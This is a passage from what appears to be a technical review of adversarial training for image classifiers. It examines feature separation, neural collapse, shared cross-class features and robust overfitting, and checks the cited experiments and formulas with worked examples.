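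t-SNE is better at showing which points belong together. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that it can recover well-separated clusters. But their proof concerns points of the same cluster moving towards each other, and *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) points out that the clusters could still land on top of one another.

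A t-SNE plot can show false clusters or hide real ones. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, the pairwise distances are nearly uniform, but t-SNE produces two distinct groups. In the second, the data form two obvious clusters apart from a single badly placed point, and t-SNE produces a shapeless blob. The naturally trained network's features may therefore be less clearly clustered than they look, and the blurred plots may hide some structure.

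The difference between the training methods is still probably real, because t-SNE does not use the class labels and so is unlikely to cluster images of the same class by chance. The plots suggest that neighbouring features share a class more often after natural training, but they do not reliably show how much more often.

Even an accurate plot would not show that mixed features cause overfitting. The standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 49.44% under the 20-step attack, so the features of about half of the attacked images had to lie on the wrong side of a class boundary, whatever the cause of the errors.

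The plots also contain only test images, so they cannot show whether the features of training images are better separated. Li and colleagues chose their checkpoints on a validation set, so the plots presumably show networks from before the late fall in test robustness. The paper's numerical comparisons of feature similarity cover standard adversarial training and ATFS, but not natural training. Li and colleagues suggest only that poor features "could be one key reason" for the weak performance.

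### Measuring separation with neural collapse

Research on neural collapse provides exact measures of separation. Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the training error was close to zero (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020). The features of the training images settled into a simple, symmetrical arrangement.

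Let $h_{i,c}$ be the feature vector of the *i*-th example of class *c*, $\mu_c$ the mean of that class's features, $\mu_G$ the mean over all *C* classes, and $w_c$ the last layer's weights for class *c*. Two matrices describe the scatter within classes and between them:

$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname{avg}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname{avg}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

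Neural collapse has four parts, each with a measure that falls towards zero as the collapse proceeds. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later applied the measures below to adversarial training in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*.

| Part | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | The features of each class shrink to their mean | $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W)$ |
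| NC2 | The class means, measured from $\mu_G$, reach equal lengths and equal, maximal angles | Standard deviation of the lengths; average distance of the cosines from $-\frac{1}{C-1}$ |
| NC3 | Each $w_c$ points in the same direction as its class mean | Distance between the two after scaling both to length 1 |
| NC4 | The network always picks the class with the nearest mean | Share of examples on which the network and this rule disagree |

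The symbol † denotes a pseudo-inverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of division. With one-dimensional features and two classes, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. If the class means are at 2 and −2 and the variance within each class is 1, NC1 is 1/4. If the variance within each class shrinks to 0.04, NC1 falls to 0.01. Multiplying all the features by ten leaves NC1 unchanged, so larger features alone can't improve a network's score.

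The value −1/(*C*−1) in NC2 follows because the class means, measured from the overall mean, add up to zero. If they are all scaled to length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, the squared length of their sum is *C* plus *C*(*C*−1) times that cosine, which is zero only when the cosine is −1/(*C*−1). The angle between class means is therefore 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

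By these measures, neural collapse is complete when intra-class similarity and the separation between classes are both at their maximum. Adversarially trained networks lack this complete collapse, if the diagnosis from the t-SNE plots is right.

### Clusters that form on the training data only

Papyan and colleagues reported that naturally trained networks became more robust as neural collapse progressed. Yet a standard PGD attack still reduces the accuracy of such networks to almost zero, and Su and colleagues tried to explain how both could be true. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet-18, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, and repeated the experiments on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The main experiments used ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. At each epoch they measured, they attacked the current version of the network.

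| Training | Clean training images | Attacked training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Collapse | No collapse | No collapse |
| Standard adversarial training | Collapse | Collapse, with more scatter | Further from collapse than after natural training |
| TRADES | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse |

In the naturally trained networks, random noise with the same variance as the perturbation budget barely disturbed the clusters, but the attack destroyed them. It moved the features to almost the same direction as the mean of a wrong class rather than scattering them at random. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping". Tight clusters therefore gave no protection, because a small change to the image carried its features from one cluster to another.

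Adversarial training removed this weakness on the training data. The attacked images also formed clusters, and the angles between the clean and attacked class means shrank almost to zero, so the two sets of clusters coincided. A classifier that picked the class with the nearest mean was also robust on these images.

With enough training, adversarial training produces nearly ideal, well-separated features for the images it trains on, even under attack. This contradicts the simplest reading of the 2022 diagnosis, that adversarial training cannot produce such features. However, the feature clusters do not carry over to test images, so a network can have tight clusters on the training set and still show severe robust overfitting. Making training features within each class more similar is therefore not enough to improve robustness on new data.

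TRADES gives a second reason to doubt the diagnosis. Both parts of its loss approached zero, but the collapse measures stayed about ten times higher than with standard adversarial training. TRADES networks are still about as robust on test images, so Su and colleagues concluded that neural collapse is not necessary for robust classification.

In the test results, misclassified images raise NC1 even when every cluster is perfectly tight. Suppose a network maps every image to one of two points, 1 or −1, and sends 5% of each class to the wrong point. The class means are then 0.9 and −0.9, the variance within each class is 0.19, and NC1 is 0.19/0.81, or about 0.23. If 15% go to the wrong point, NC1 rises to 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. These error rates are close to the clean errors of natural and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so the errors alone could produce a large difference in NC1.

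The same experiments provide little evidence about the late fall in robust test accuracy. Su and colleagues saw robust overfitting with both adversarial methods. But in the final stage of standard adversarial training, robust test accuracy rose again while the NC2 measure on the test data also rose, meaning the class means moved further from the ideal arrangement. If worse separation always caused lower robustness, robust accuracy and NC2 should not have risen together. However, this is a single observation from very long runs.

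Most of these measurements concern the second-to-last layer, and earlier layers can look quite different. In naturally trained networks, attacked and clean images clustered to almost the same degree in the early layers. Classifiers that picked the nearest class mean in these layers still recognised about 40% of the attacked images, in both the training and test sets. However, the attack targeted the whole network, and one aimed directly at the early layers would probably have done more damage.

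### Richer features and transfer

Features that separate the training classes less neatly may contain more information about the images. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took pairs of random test images and altered the first until its second-last-layer features matched those of the second. The altered image usually still looked like the first when they used a naturally trained ResNet-50, but came to look like the second when they used an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's features therefore held enough information to reconstruct the main content of the picture, even for images from classes absent from the training data.

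Under complete collapse, all dogs would have identical features, and nobody could reconstruct a particular dog from them. Some of the dissimilarity within a class that Li and colleagues treat as a defect may therefore be useful information about how the images differ. However, the comparison relies largely on how the reconstructed images look and does not measure how well the features separate classes.

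Transfer learning gives a numerical test of how useful features are for other tasks. It reuses a network trained on one dataset, the source, for another, the target. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared networks that had trained on ImageNet naturally or adversarially, using 12 target datasets. In the fixed-feature version they left the network unchanged and trained only a new linear classifier on its features. In the full-network version they continued training all the weights. All the accuracies are on unaltered images, and five of the datasets show the range of results:

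| Target dataset | Fixed features, natural | Fixed features, adversarial | Full network, natural | Full network, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

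When the features were fixed and only a linear classifier was trained on them, the adversarially trained networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets, though some differences were negligible. A linear classifier does well only if a flat boundary can separate the classes. Adversarial training on ImageNet therefore gave features that separated the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes much better, even though the networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Retraining the whole network mostly removed the difference. The best adversarially trained networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects in images.

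Among six architectures adversarially trained with the same large perturbation budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better to CIFAR-10. But an adversarially trained network could transfer better than a naturally trained one despite much lower ImageNet accuracy. With one architecture, the naturally trained network reached 73.66% on ImageNet and 96.08% on CIFAR-10 after transfer, while the adversarially trained one reached 56.78% and 97.27%.

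The size of the CIFAR gains depends partly on image resolution. Enlarging a 32-pixel-wide image to 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of 49. A difference of 1 in the original pixel then has an ℓ2 length of 7, so training a network to ignore perturbations of length 3 does not make it ignore that difference. Salman and colleagues found that perturbation budgets of 3 and 1 worked best for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whereas most other datasets needed budgets about ten times smaller. When they first shrank all the images to 32 × 32 pixels, accuracy varied with the budget in much the same way across datasets.

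They also picked the best budget for each target dataset. They used separate training runs to choose the budget and to produce the final figures, which guards against a lucky result, but adversarial training still had an extra setting to tune. The results show that a well-chosen amount of adversarial training can improve features for transfer, but not that a network trained at the usual robustness budget will transfer better to any given task.

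### Stability under attack

Engstrom and colleagues tested how far an attack can move the features by repeating their matching experiment with a limit on how much they could change the first image. In the naturally trained network, a small change brought its features close to those of an unrelated image. In the adversarially trained network, a close match required changes much larger than the budget used in training. Adversarial training thus limits the cluster leaping that defeats naturally trained networks.

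Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far attacks move the features of 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits. Three networks were trained naturally, and each of the others was trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets. They defined displacement as the average distance between an image's clean and attacked features, divided by the typical distance between two clean images. In all 45 comparisons, which covered three training methods, three test attacks and five budgets, the average displacement was no larger after adversarial training than after natural training.

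The paper also reports that displacement and accuracy can rank defences in opposite orders. The defence that lost the least accuracy to its own training attack had the largest displacement across the attacks at medium and higher budgets. But that training attack was easy, since it moved only the most sensitive pixel by the full budget, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by that amount. At the same nominal budget, the naturally trained networks lost an average of 5.5 percentage points of accuracy to that attack and 23.2 to FGSM.

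Under a common attack, the two measures agree on the order. The table gives the results for FGSM at the largest budget.

| Training | Accuracy lost (points) | Displacement of features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Against the easy attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Against FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

The accuracy loss did not shrink in proportion to the displacement. Training against the easy attack removed 28% of the displacement but only 16% of the accuracy loss, while training against FGSM removed 50% of the displacement and 62% of the accuracy loss. Distance alone doesn't determine whether features cross a class boundary. The main measurements also come from a three-dimensional embedding of the features, which can distort distances much as t-SNE does, and the networks were far smaller than those used for photographs.

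Other recent work measured the whole region of images that a network assigns to a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times to sample the region, then estimated its number of dimensions with the participation ratio:

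$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give three dimensions, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give two, because one direction has most of the variance.

The images that a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class formed a region with about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, whereas real images of one class had about ten. Because this region is so large, almost any image is close to one that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. In the most robust networks, some samples for the classes with the fewest dimensions looked like horses, dogs or deer.

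By this measure, robust networks define their classes more tightly than ordinary ones. But the measurements are of images, so they do not show how well the second-last layer separates its features. The relationship is also only a correlation, and the 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks. On test images that they classify correctly, robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. Salvatore and colleagues may therefore have sampled a more extreme part of each class in the robust networks, which could account for some of the difference.

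The features of adversarially trained networks are poorer only in how well they separate the classes the network was trained on when tested on new data. They can transfer better to other tasks, and attacks move them less. A network can separate classes less well and still be more robust because robust accuracy depends on how far the features are from the class boundary relative to how far an attack can move them.

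Suppose the features lie on a line and have a standard deviation of 1 within each of two classes. A naturally trained network places the class means 5 units either side of the boundary, but an attack can move any feature by 10 units. Its accuracy is almost 100% on clean inputs and almost zero under attack. An adversarially trained network places the means only 1.5 units from the boundary but limits how far an attack can move a feature to 1 unit, which gives a clean accuracy of 93% and a robust accuracy of 69%. Moving its means out to 3 units would raise clean accuracy to 99.9%, but if the attack could then move features by 3 units, robust accuracy would fall to 50%.

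## Does separating the classes more help robustness or harm it?

Researchers have long recommended making the features of each class compact and pushing different classes apart. *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) lists this as a recognised way to improve robustness. *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual argument that two classes are harder to confuse when their centres are far apart, so the distance between any two centres should be as large as possible.

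Other findings suggest that separating the classes more may harm robustness. Wei and colleagues linked robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share, and a 2021 study found that adversarial training brings related classes closer together.

### The case for more separation

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that the classes overlapped heavily in the network's second-to-last-layer features after both natural and adversarial training. The paper calls for a method that both clusters and separates the classes.

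Theory also links separation to robustness, but it mostly concerns separation between the images, not between the network's features. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites several proofs that the best achievable robustness improves as the classes in the data move apart. Training cannot change the images, and Yang and colleagues had already found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the image classes are well separated. Whether a network should also keep its features for those classes far apart is a separate question.

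Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*. In a network trained on attacked digits, they found that an image's nearest neighbours from other classes came mostly from a single class. For a 5, they were mainly 8s. The researchers treated this closeness as a weakness and designed NNPRAT, a method that removes whatever an image's output vector has in common with that of its nearest neighbour from another class. The table compares NNPRAT's AutoAttack accuracy with that of MART, on which it builds, and two other methods, including squeeze training, which penalises the difference between the most and least harmful perturbations of an image.

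| Dataset | MART | TRADES | Squeeze training | NNPRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.49% | 49.37% | 50.50% | 49.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.13% | 24.71% | 25.61% | 26.31% |
| SVHN | 44.98% | 49.51% | 50.54% | 48.35% |

NNPRAT improves on MART on every dataset but beats the other two methods only on CIFAR-100. It also raises the ratio of between-class to within-class spread on attacked CIFAR-100 images from 0.13 to 0.46.

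It is doubtful that removing the overlap caused these gains. The published formula is

$$\tilde z=z-\lambda\,\frac{\langle z,z^*\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\,z$$

where *z* is the image's output vector and *z*\* is its neighbour's. The formula subtracts a multiple of *z* from itself, so it shortens the vector without changing its direction. Take *z* = (3, 1) and *z*\* = (2, 2). Removing the neighbour's direction completely would leave (1, −1), but the formula with λ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.2), which points the same way as before. Singh and colleagues set λ to 0.001, which shortens the vector by less than 0.1% in this example. If their code follows the formula, the improvement probably has another source, such as the extra loss on clean images. They also report only the best checkpoint, so the results do not show whether the method reduces the late fall in robustness.

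### Features that several classes share

Wheels are evidence for both "car" and "truck". Wei and colleagues call such a feature cross-class, whereas a class-specific feature, such as a deer's antlers, is evidence for one class only. To measure how much a network relies on cross-class features, they split each logit into the contributions of individual features. The logit for class *i* is the sum of each feature times its weight, and the attribution vector lists the terms of that sum:

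$$A_i(x)=\big(g_1(x)\,W_{i1},\ \dots,\ g_n(x)\,W_{in}\big)$$

They average this vector over the attacked test images of class *i*, compare the averages of every two classes, and add up the positive similarities. The result is the Class Attribution Similarity (CAS):

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(\cos(A_i,A_j),\,0\big)$$

Suppose a network has three features: wheels, a car roof and a cargo bed. The average car has the values (2, 3, 0) and the average truck (2, 0, 3). If the network gives a weight of 1 to each feature that a class has, the attribution vectors are also (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3), with a similarity of 0.31. If it reduces both wheel weights to 0.2, it still detects wheels but hardly uses them. The vectors become (0.4, 3, 0) and (0.4, 0, 3), and their similarity falls to 0.02.

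With ten classes the sum has 90 terms, so CAS can range from 0 to 90. Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and it was most robust at epoch 108. At a budget of 8/255, CAS fell from 25.6 at that epoch to 9.0 at the end of training, or from 0.28 to 0.10 in average similarity per pair. The table also includes robust accuracy and two larger budgets.

| Budget | CAS: epoch 10, best, last | Robust accuracy: epoch 10, best, last |
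|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7, 25.6, 9.0 | 36.9%, 47.8%, 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6, 18.9, 8.7 | 29.8%, 38.7%, 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4, 17.5, 8.4 | 23.8%, 31.3%, 28.1% |

At larger budgets, the network never relies as much on shared features, so it has fewer to lose. CAS falls by 9.1 instead of 16.6, and robust accuracy also falls by less. At 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, CAS hardly differs between the best and last checkpoints.

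CAS was also lower at the last checkpoint than at the best one on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The same drop occurred under ℓ2 attacks and in a small vision transformer (DeiT-Ti). In single-step training, CAS dropped to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting.

In natural training, CAS changed little late in the run. It was well below the 20 or more that Wei and colleagues describe as typical of adversarial training, but they measured it on clean images for natural training, so the two levels are not directly comparable.

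Wei and colleagues explain the fall using the example of wheels, a feature that cars and trucks share. Early in training, wheels help the network rule out the eight CIFAR-10 classes that are neither cars nor trucks, which greatly reduces the loss. But wheels also raise the "truck" logit for every car, and with one-hot labels the loss penalises any probability given to "truck". Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. Those features alone are less reliable on new images under attack.

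Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction illustrate this. For one attacked image of a car, the best checkpoint used the whole vehicle, including a wheel, and classified it correctly, while the last checkpoint used only the roof and got it wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that many images show no such readable pattern.

All this evidence is correlational, and high CAS does not guarantee robustness. At 8/255, the network's CAS was much higher at epoch 10 than at the end of training, but its robust accuracy was 5.6 points lower, presumably because it had not yet learned enough.

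The loss of robustness could also partly explain the fall in CAS. CAS depends on the features of attacked images, and each attack targets the current network. If the network becomes easier to attack, its features for an attacked car contain less evidence for "car", and the attribution vectors change even if the last layer's weights do not. Comparing the checkpoints only on images that both classify correctly under attack would reduce this problem.

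### A model with three classes

To support their explanation, Wei and colleagues analysed a problem with three classes and six features. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. For an input from class 1, the class's own feature $E_1$ and its two shared features $S_{12}$ and $S_{13}$ are independent normal variables with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other three features are zero.

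By symmetry, a linear classifier needs only two weights, $w_1$ for the classes' own features and $w_2$ for the shared ones, and neither may be negative. The score of class 1 is $w_1E_1+w_2(S_{12}+S_{13})$. In the difference between the scores of classes 1 and 2, the feature that both share cancels out:

$$f_1-f_2=w_1(E_1-E_2)+w_2(S_{13}-S_{23})$$

So $S_{13}$, which classes 1 and 3 share, helps to distinguish class 1 from class 2. The attacker lowers $E_1$ and $S_{13}$ by ε and raises $E_2$ and $S_{23}$ by ε. In terms of the original values, class 1 then leads class 2 by

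$$w_1(E_1-2\epsilon)+w_2(S_{13}-2\epsilon)$$

Its lead over class 3 is the same with $S_{12}$ in place of $S_{13}$, and one perturbation minimises both leads.

The training loss is minus the smaller of the two leads, averaged over inputs, plus a penalty on large weights. The smaller lead contains the smaller of $S_{12}$ and $S_{13}$, whose average is μ − σ/√π. The loss is therefore

$$L=-(\mu-2\epsilon)\,w_1-\Big(\mu-2\epsilon-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big)w_2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(w_1^2+w_2^2\big)$$

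Setting the derivatives to zero, and replacing a negative weight with zero, gives

$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu-2\epsilon-\sigma/\sqrt\pi}{\lambda}\Big)$$

The classifier uses the classes' own features for any budget ε below μ/2, but it uses the shared features only if ε is below (μ − σ/√π)/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.6, this second threshold is about 0.33, so training drops the shared features at ε = 0.4.

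Wei and colleagues also proved that raising $w_2$ from zero towards $w_1$ always makes class 1 more likely to outscore a given rival under attack. At a budget of 0.4, this probability rises from about 63% without the shared features ($w_2 = 0$) to about 68% when the two weights are equal. Training therefore seems to discard useful shared features.

But a correct classification requires class 1 to outscore both rivals at once. Without the shared features, its lead over each rival is the same, so it beats both or neither. With them, an unusually low value of either $S_{12}$ or $S_{13}$ can let one rival win. The same values of μ and σ give these probabilities:

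| Budget | Features used | Beats one given rival | Beats both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Own only | 84% | 84% |
| 0.2 | Own and shared equally | 92% | 87% |
| 0.4 | Own only | 63% | 63% |
| 0.4 | Own and shared equally | 68% | 53% |

At a budget of 0.4, using the shared features equally lowers the robust accuracy of the three-class problem by ten points, so training correctly drops them. At 0.2 they help, and training keeps them. More generally, adding a small amount of the shared features starts to reduce three-class robust accuracy at exactly the threshold where training drops them. The model thus shows that shared features are more sensitive to the budget, but not that adversarial training discards features it should have kept.

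The theorem also describes the effect of changing the budget, not the effect of training for longer. If $w_2$ starts at zero and follows the gradient in small steps, it rises steadily to its final value when the budget is below the threshold, and stays at zero when the budget is above it. Unlike CAS in real networks, it never rises and then falls. The loss is also an average over the whole distribution, so the model has no training set to overfit.

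Wei and colleagues use the threshold to explain why robust overfitting is worst at moderate budgets. They argue that increasing the budget up to 8/255 makes the network forget more shared features, but that beyond 8/255 it learns fewer of them to begin with. Both effects are plausible, but the theorem does not predict the budget at which the second should outweigh the first.

### Why softer labels might preserve shared features

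If one-hot labels make the network stop using wheels as a feature, a target that gives "truck" some probability for a picture of a car should weaken that effect. When Wei and colleagues trained with soft labels from distillation, the best and last checkpoints had similar CAS.

In the three-class model, they represent soft labels by giving the original loss a weight of 1 − β and adding a reward, with weight β, for the average score of the two wrong classes. Shared features raise those scores by much more than the classes' own features do, so the classifier has a new reason to use them. The threshold rises to

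$$\epsilon_1=\frac12\Big(\frac{\mu}{1-\beta}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big)$$

With β = 0.2 and the earlier values of μ and σ, this is about 0.46 instead of 0.33. At a budget of 0.4, $w_2$ is then a little over a third of $w_1$ instead of zero. The probability of beating one given rival rises from 63% to 67%, but the probability of beating both falls to 59%. The theorem shows that softer labels preserve shared features, but not that they improve robustness.

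In this symmetrical model, softening every label equally works as well as distillation, but the classes in CIFAR-10 are not symmetrical. A car shares wheels with trucks and almost nothing with frogs, so a soft label that favours "truck" should preserve more shared features than one that treats all the wrong classes alike. This loosely fits the experiments, in which temporal ensembling reduced the late fall in robustness far more than uniform label smoothing did.

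Those results also fit the label-noise account, which leads *Soften to Defend* (2024) to propose making the labels more accurate. Softer labels would help on either account. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by moving the same amount of probability from the correct class to either related or unrelated classes. If shared features matter, moving it to related classes should work better, even for images that are easy to classify.

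### Related classes move closer together

In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) give independent evidence that robust networks use similarities between classes. They removed the non-linear parts of trained networks, such as ReLU layers and batch normalisation, leaving a single matrix with one vector of pixel weights per class. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, these vectors formed two groups, one for the six animals and one for the four vehicles. Cosine similarities were close to 1 within each group and close to −1 between them. Natural training did not produce this clear pattern.

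A network without its non-linear parts only roughly approximates the original, so Bai and colleagues checked the result in two ways. They measured distances between the average features of each class in the complete networks, and again found that adversarial training placed related classes closer together. They also trained classifiers that were linear from the start. Only the adversarially trained one clearly grouped related classes, and its accuracy under a PGD attack was 20.80%, compared with 4.36% for the naturally trained one.

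The linear case suggests why robustness might bring related classes together. An attacker with a budget of ε can shift the difference between two classes' scores by ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If the weights for "cat" and "dog" are (2, −1) and (1.8, −0.9), a budget of 0.1 can shift the difference by 0.03. If the weights are (2, −1) and (−2, 1), the same budget can shift it by 0.6. Moving two classes' weights apart increases the distance between their scores but also lets the attacker change that distance more. Where two classes look alike, most of the extra weight falls on faint differences that an attacker can reverse.

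Bai and colleagues then strengthened the grouping deliberately. Their penalty pulls the logits within each group towards the group's average, which limits how far "cat" can exceed "dog" but lets all the animals differ freely from the vehicles. This is nearly the opposite of pushing every pair of classes apart. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it:

| Training | Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy (20 steps) | AutoAttack accuracy |
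|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | Best | 84.20% | 50.12% | 46.58% |
| Standard adversarial | Last | 84.27% | 46.50% | 41.90% |
| With grouping penalty | Best | 85.43% | 52.54% | 47.21% |
| With grouping penalty | Last | 85.53% | 47.78% | 43.21% |

Every figure improved, but the gain at the best checkpoint was 2.4 points under PGD and only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues repeated several attacks five times on the best checkpoint, but they were attacking the same trained network each time, so the 0.6-point gain could be due to variation between training runs.

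The penalty had little effect on robust overfitting. The late fall in accuracy shrank from 4.7 points to 4.0 under AutoAttack but grew from 3.6 to 4.8 under PGD. If losing shared features causes the fall, one might have expected strengthening the similarities between classes to reduce it more. But the penalty acts on logits, and a network can give "cat" and "dog" similar logits without using the same features for both.

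The grouping did help networks recognise unfamiliar members of a broader category. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on some of the classes in four categories of CIFAR-100, then tested whether it assigned other classes to the right category. Accuracy was 80.75% after natural training, 82.50% after adversarial training and 84.75% with the penalty added. When all four categories were kinds of animal, the figures were 30.25%, 28.00% and 28.75%, so the benefit depended on the categories being clearly distinct.

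Attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mostly caused it to misclassify one animal as another. The success rate between animals and vehicles was close to zero. Advocates of separation could cite these errors as a reason to push cats and dogs apart, although the two may lie close together because they share most of the features that survive an attack, such as fur and four legs.

### Can both views be right?

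The two views conflict less than they seem to, partly because CAS does not measure how far apart the classes' features are. In the example with wheels, changing only the last layer's weights lowers the similarity of the car and truck attributions from 0.31 to 0.02. The average features of the two classes stay at (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.31. A network can therefore stop using shared features without moving the classes' features further apart.

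Attribution similarity depends on which coordinates the network uses. Suppose two classes have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), with last-layer weights equal to the features. Their attribution vectors are at right angles, so the similarity is 0. Rotating both the features and the weights by 45 degrees leaves every logit and every angle between features unchanged, but both attribution vectors become (0.5, 0.5), and the similarity is 1. Features in a ResNet usually can't be negative, which rules out many such rotations and makes CAS less arbitrary in practice, but a change in CAS alone still isn't enough to determine how separation changed.

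*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses "overlap" in yet another sense, to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. The paper argues that adversarial training reduces this overlap because the network abandons its non-robust features. Less overlap of this kind is compatible with more sharing between classes, since a network with fewer features may use each of them for more classes.

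The call for separation also combines two demands, that each class be compact and that different classes be far apart, and the first can be met without the second. Suppose the features of cats and dogs are centred 2 units apart, both are 10 units from trucks, and the features within each class scatter by only 0.1. Every class is compact, but cats and dogs are still close to each other. Making each class more compact, or moving cats and dogs somewhat further apart, is therefore compatible with the grouping that Bai and colleagues found.

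Separating the classes conflicts with grouping related ones when every pair is pushed as far apart as possible. In full neural collapse, all the class means lie at equal angles, so cats are no closer to dogs than to trucks. A loss that rewards this arrangement may also encourage the network to rely on class-specific features, though the rotation example shows that equal angles do not require this. The correlations in CAS and the small gains from the grouping penalty do not test whether such a loss reduces robustness on new images.

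### An experiment that would decide

The closest existing intervention on shared features is *AGAIN* (2023). It finds the image regions that a network uses as evidence for the correct label and for a wrong one, mixes them, and trains the network to use the features in the larger region. The paper reports better accuracy on both clean and attacked images. But the method also blends feature statistics to make the features more diverse, which may account for some of the gain.

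A decisive experiment would control the use of shared features and the separation of classes independently. Starting from one checkpoint just before the learning rate drops, researchers would continue adversarial training in four ways, with the same one-hot labels and the same attack:

| | Separation left alone | Related classes pushed further apart |
|---|---|---|
| CAS free to fall | Ordinary training | Tests separation |
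| CAS held at its level at the best checkpoint | Tests shared features | Tests both together |

These experiments would measure separation relative to the scatter within each class, compute CAS on both a fixed set of attacked images and fresh attacks, and track AutoAttack accuracy over several runs. Holding CAS steady might also make the network less confident, which can reduce overfitting by itself. Control runs would therefore need to match that confidence while encouraging similarity between randomly chosen classes instead of related ones.

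If losing shared features causes robust overfitting, holding CAS steady should largely prevent the late fall in robust accuracy, and using random groups of classes should work less well. If robust accuracy falls anyway, the drop in CAS is a symptom of overfitting, not its cause. If pushing related classes apart improves robustness even while CAS stays high, separation and shared features are compatible, and a training method could aim for both.

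## How does adversarial training with feature separability work, and what does it gain?

Adversarial training with feature separability (ATFS) adds a second loss to adversarial training. This loss is lower when the network gives similar features to examples of the same class and dissimilar features to examples of different classes. Li and colleagues designed it in 2022 to correct the poor separation they saw in their t-SNE plots. It pushes all classes apart, including related ones such as cats and dogs, unlike the grouping penalty of Bai and colleagues.

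### The graph

ATFS describes the similarities it aims for in an "adversarial training graph". Each training image has two nodes in the graph, one for the clean image and one for its current adversarial version. A link joins every pair of nodes, and there are three kinds:

- a positive link between a clean image and its own adversarial version, with weight η₁
- a positive link between any other two examples of the same class, clean or adversarial, with weight η₂
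- a negative link between any two examples of different classes, with weight η₃

Li and colleagues illustrate this with five images. Images 1, 2 and 3 belong to class *a*, and images 4 and 5 to class *b*. Including the adversarial versions 1′ to 5′, there are ten nodes and 45 links. Image 1 has nine links: one to 1′, four to the rest of its class (2, 3, 2′ and 3′) and four to the other class (4, 5, 4′ and 5′).

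The full graph for 49,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have 98,000 nodes and about 4.8 billion links. Nobody has to store it, because the class labels determine every link and training uses only the part for the current mini-batch.

### From similarities to a loss

Let $h_i$ be the features of node *i* from the network's second-last layer, scaled to length 1. The product $h_i^\top h_j$ is then the cosine similarity of two nodes. ATFS turns the similarities between node *i* and all the other nodes into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax:

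$$s_{ij}=\frac{\exp(h_i^\top h_j)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(h_i^\top h_k)}$$

Li and colleagues first define the goal as the total share of the positive links minus the total share of the negative ones. Since the shares add up to 1, raising the positive total automatically lowers the negative total, so they drop the negative term. They then replace the total with an average of logarithms:

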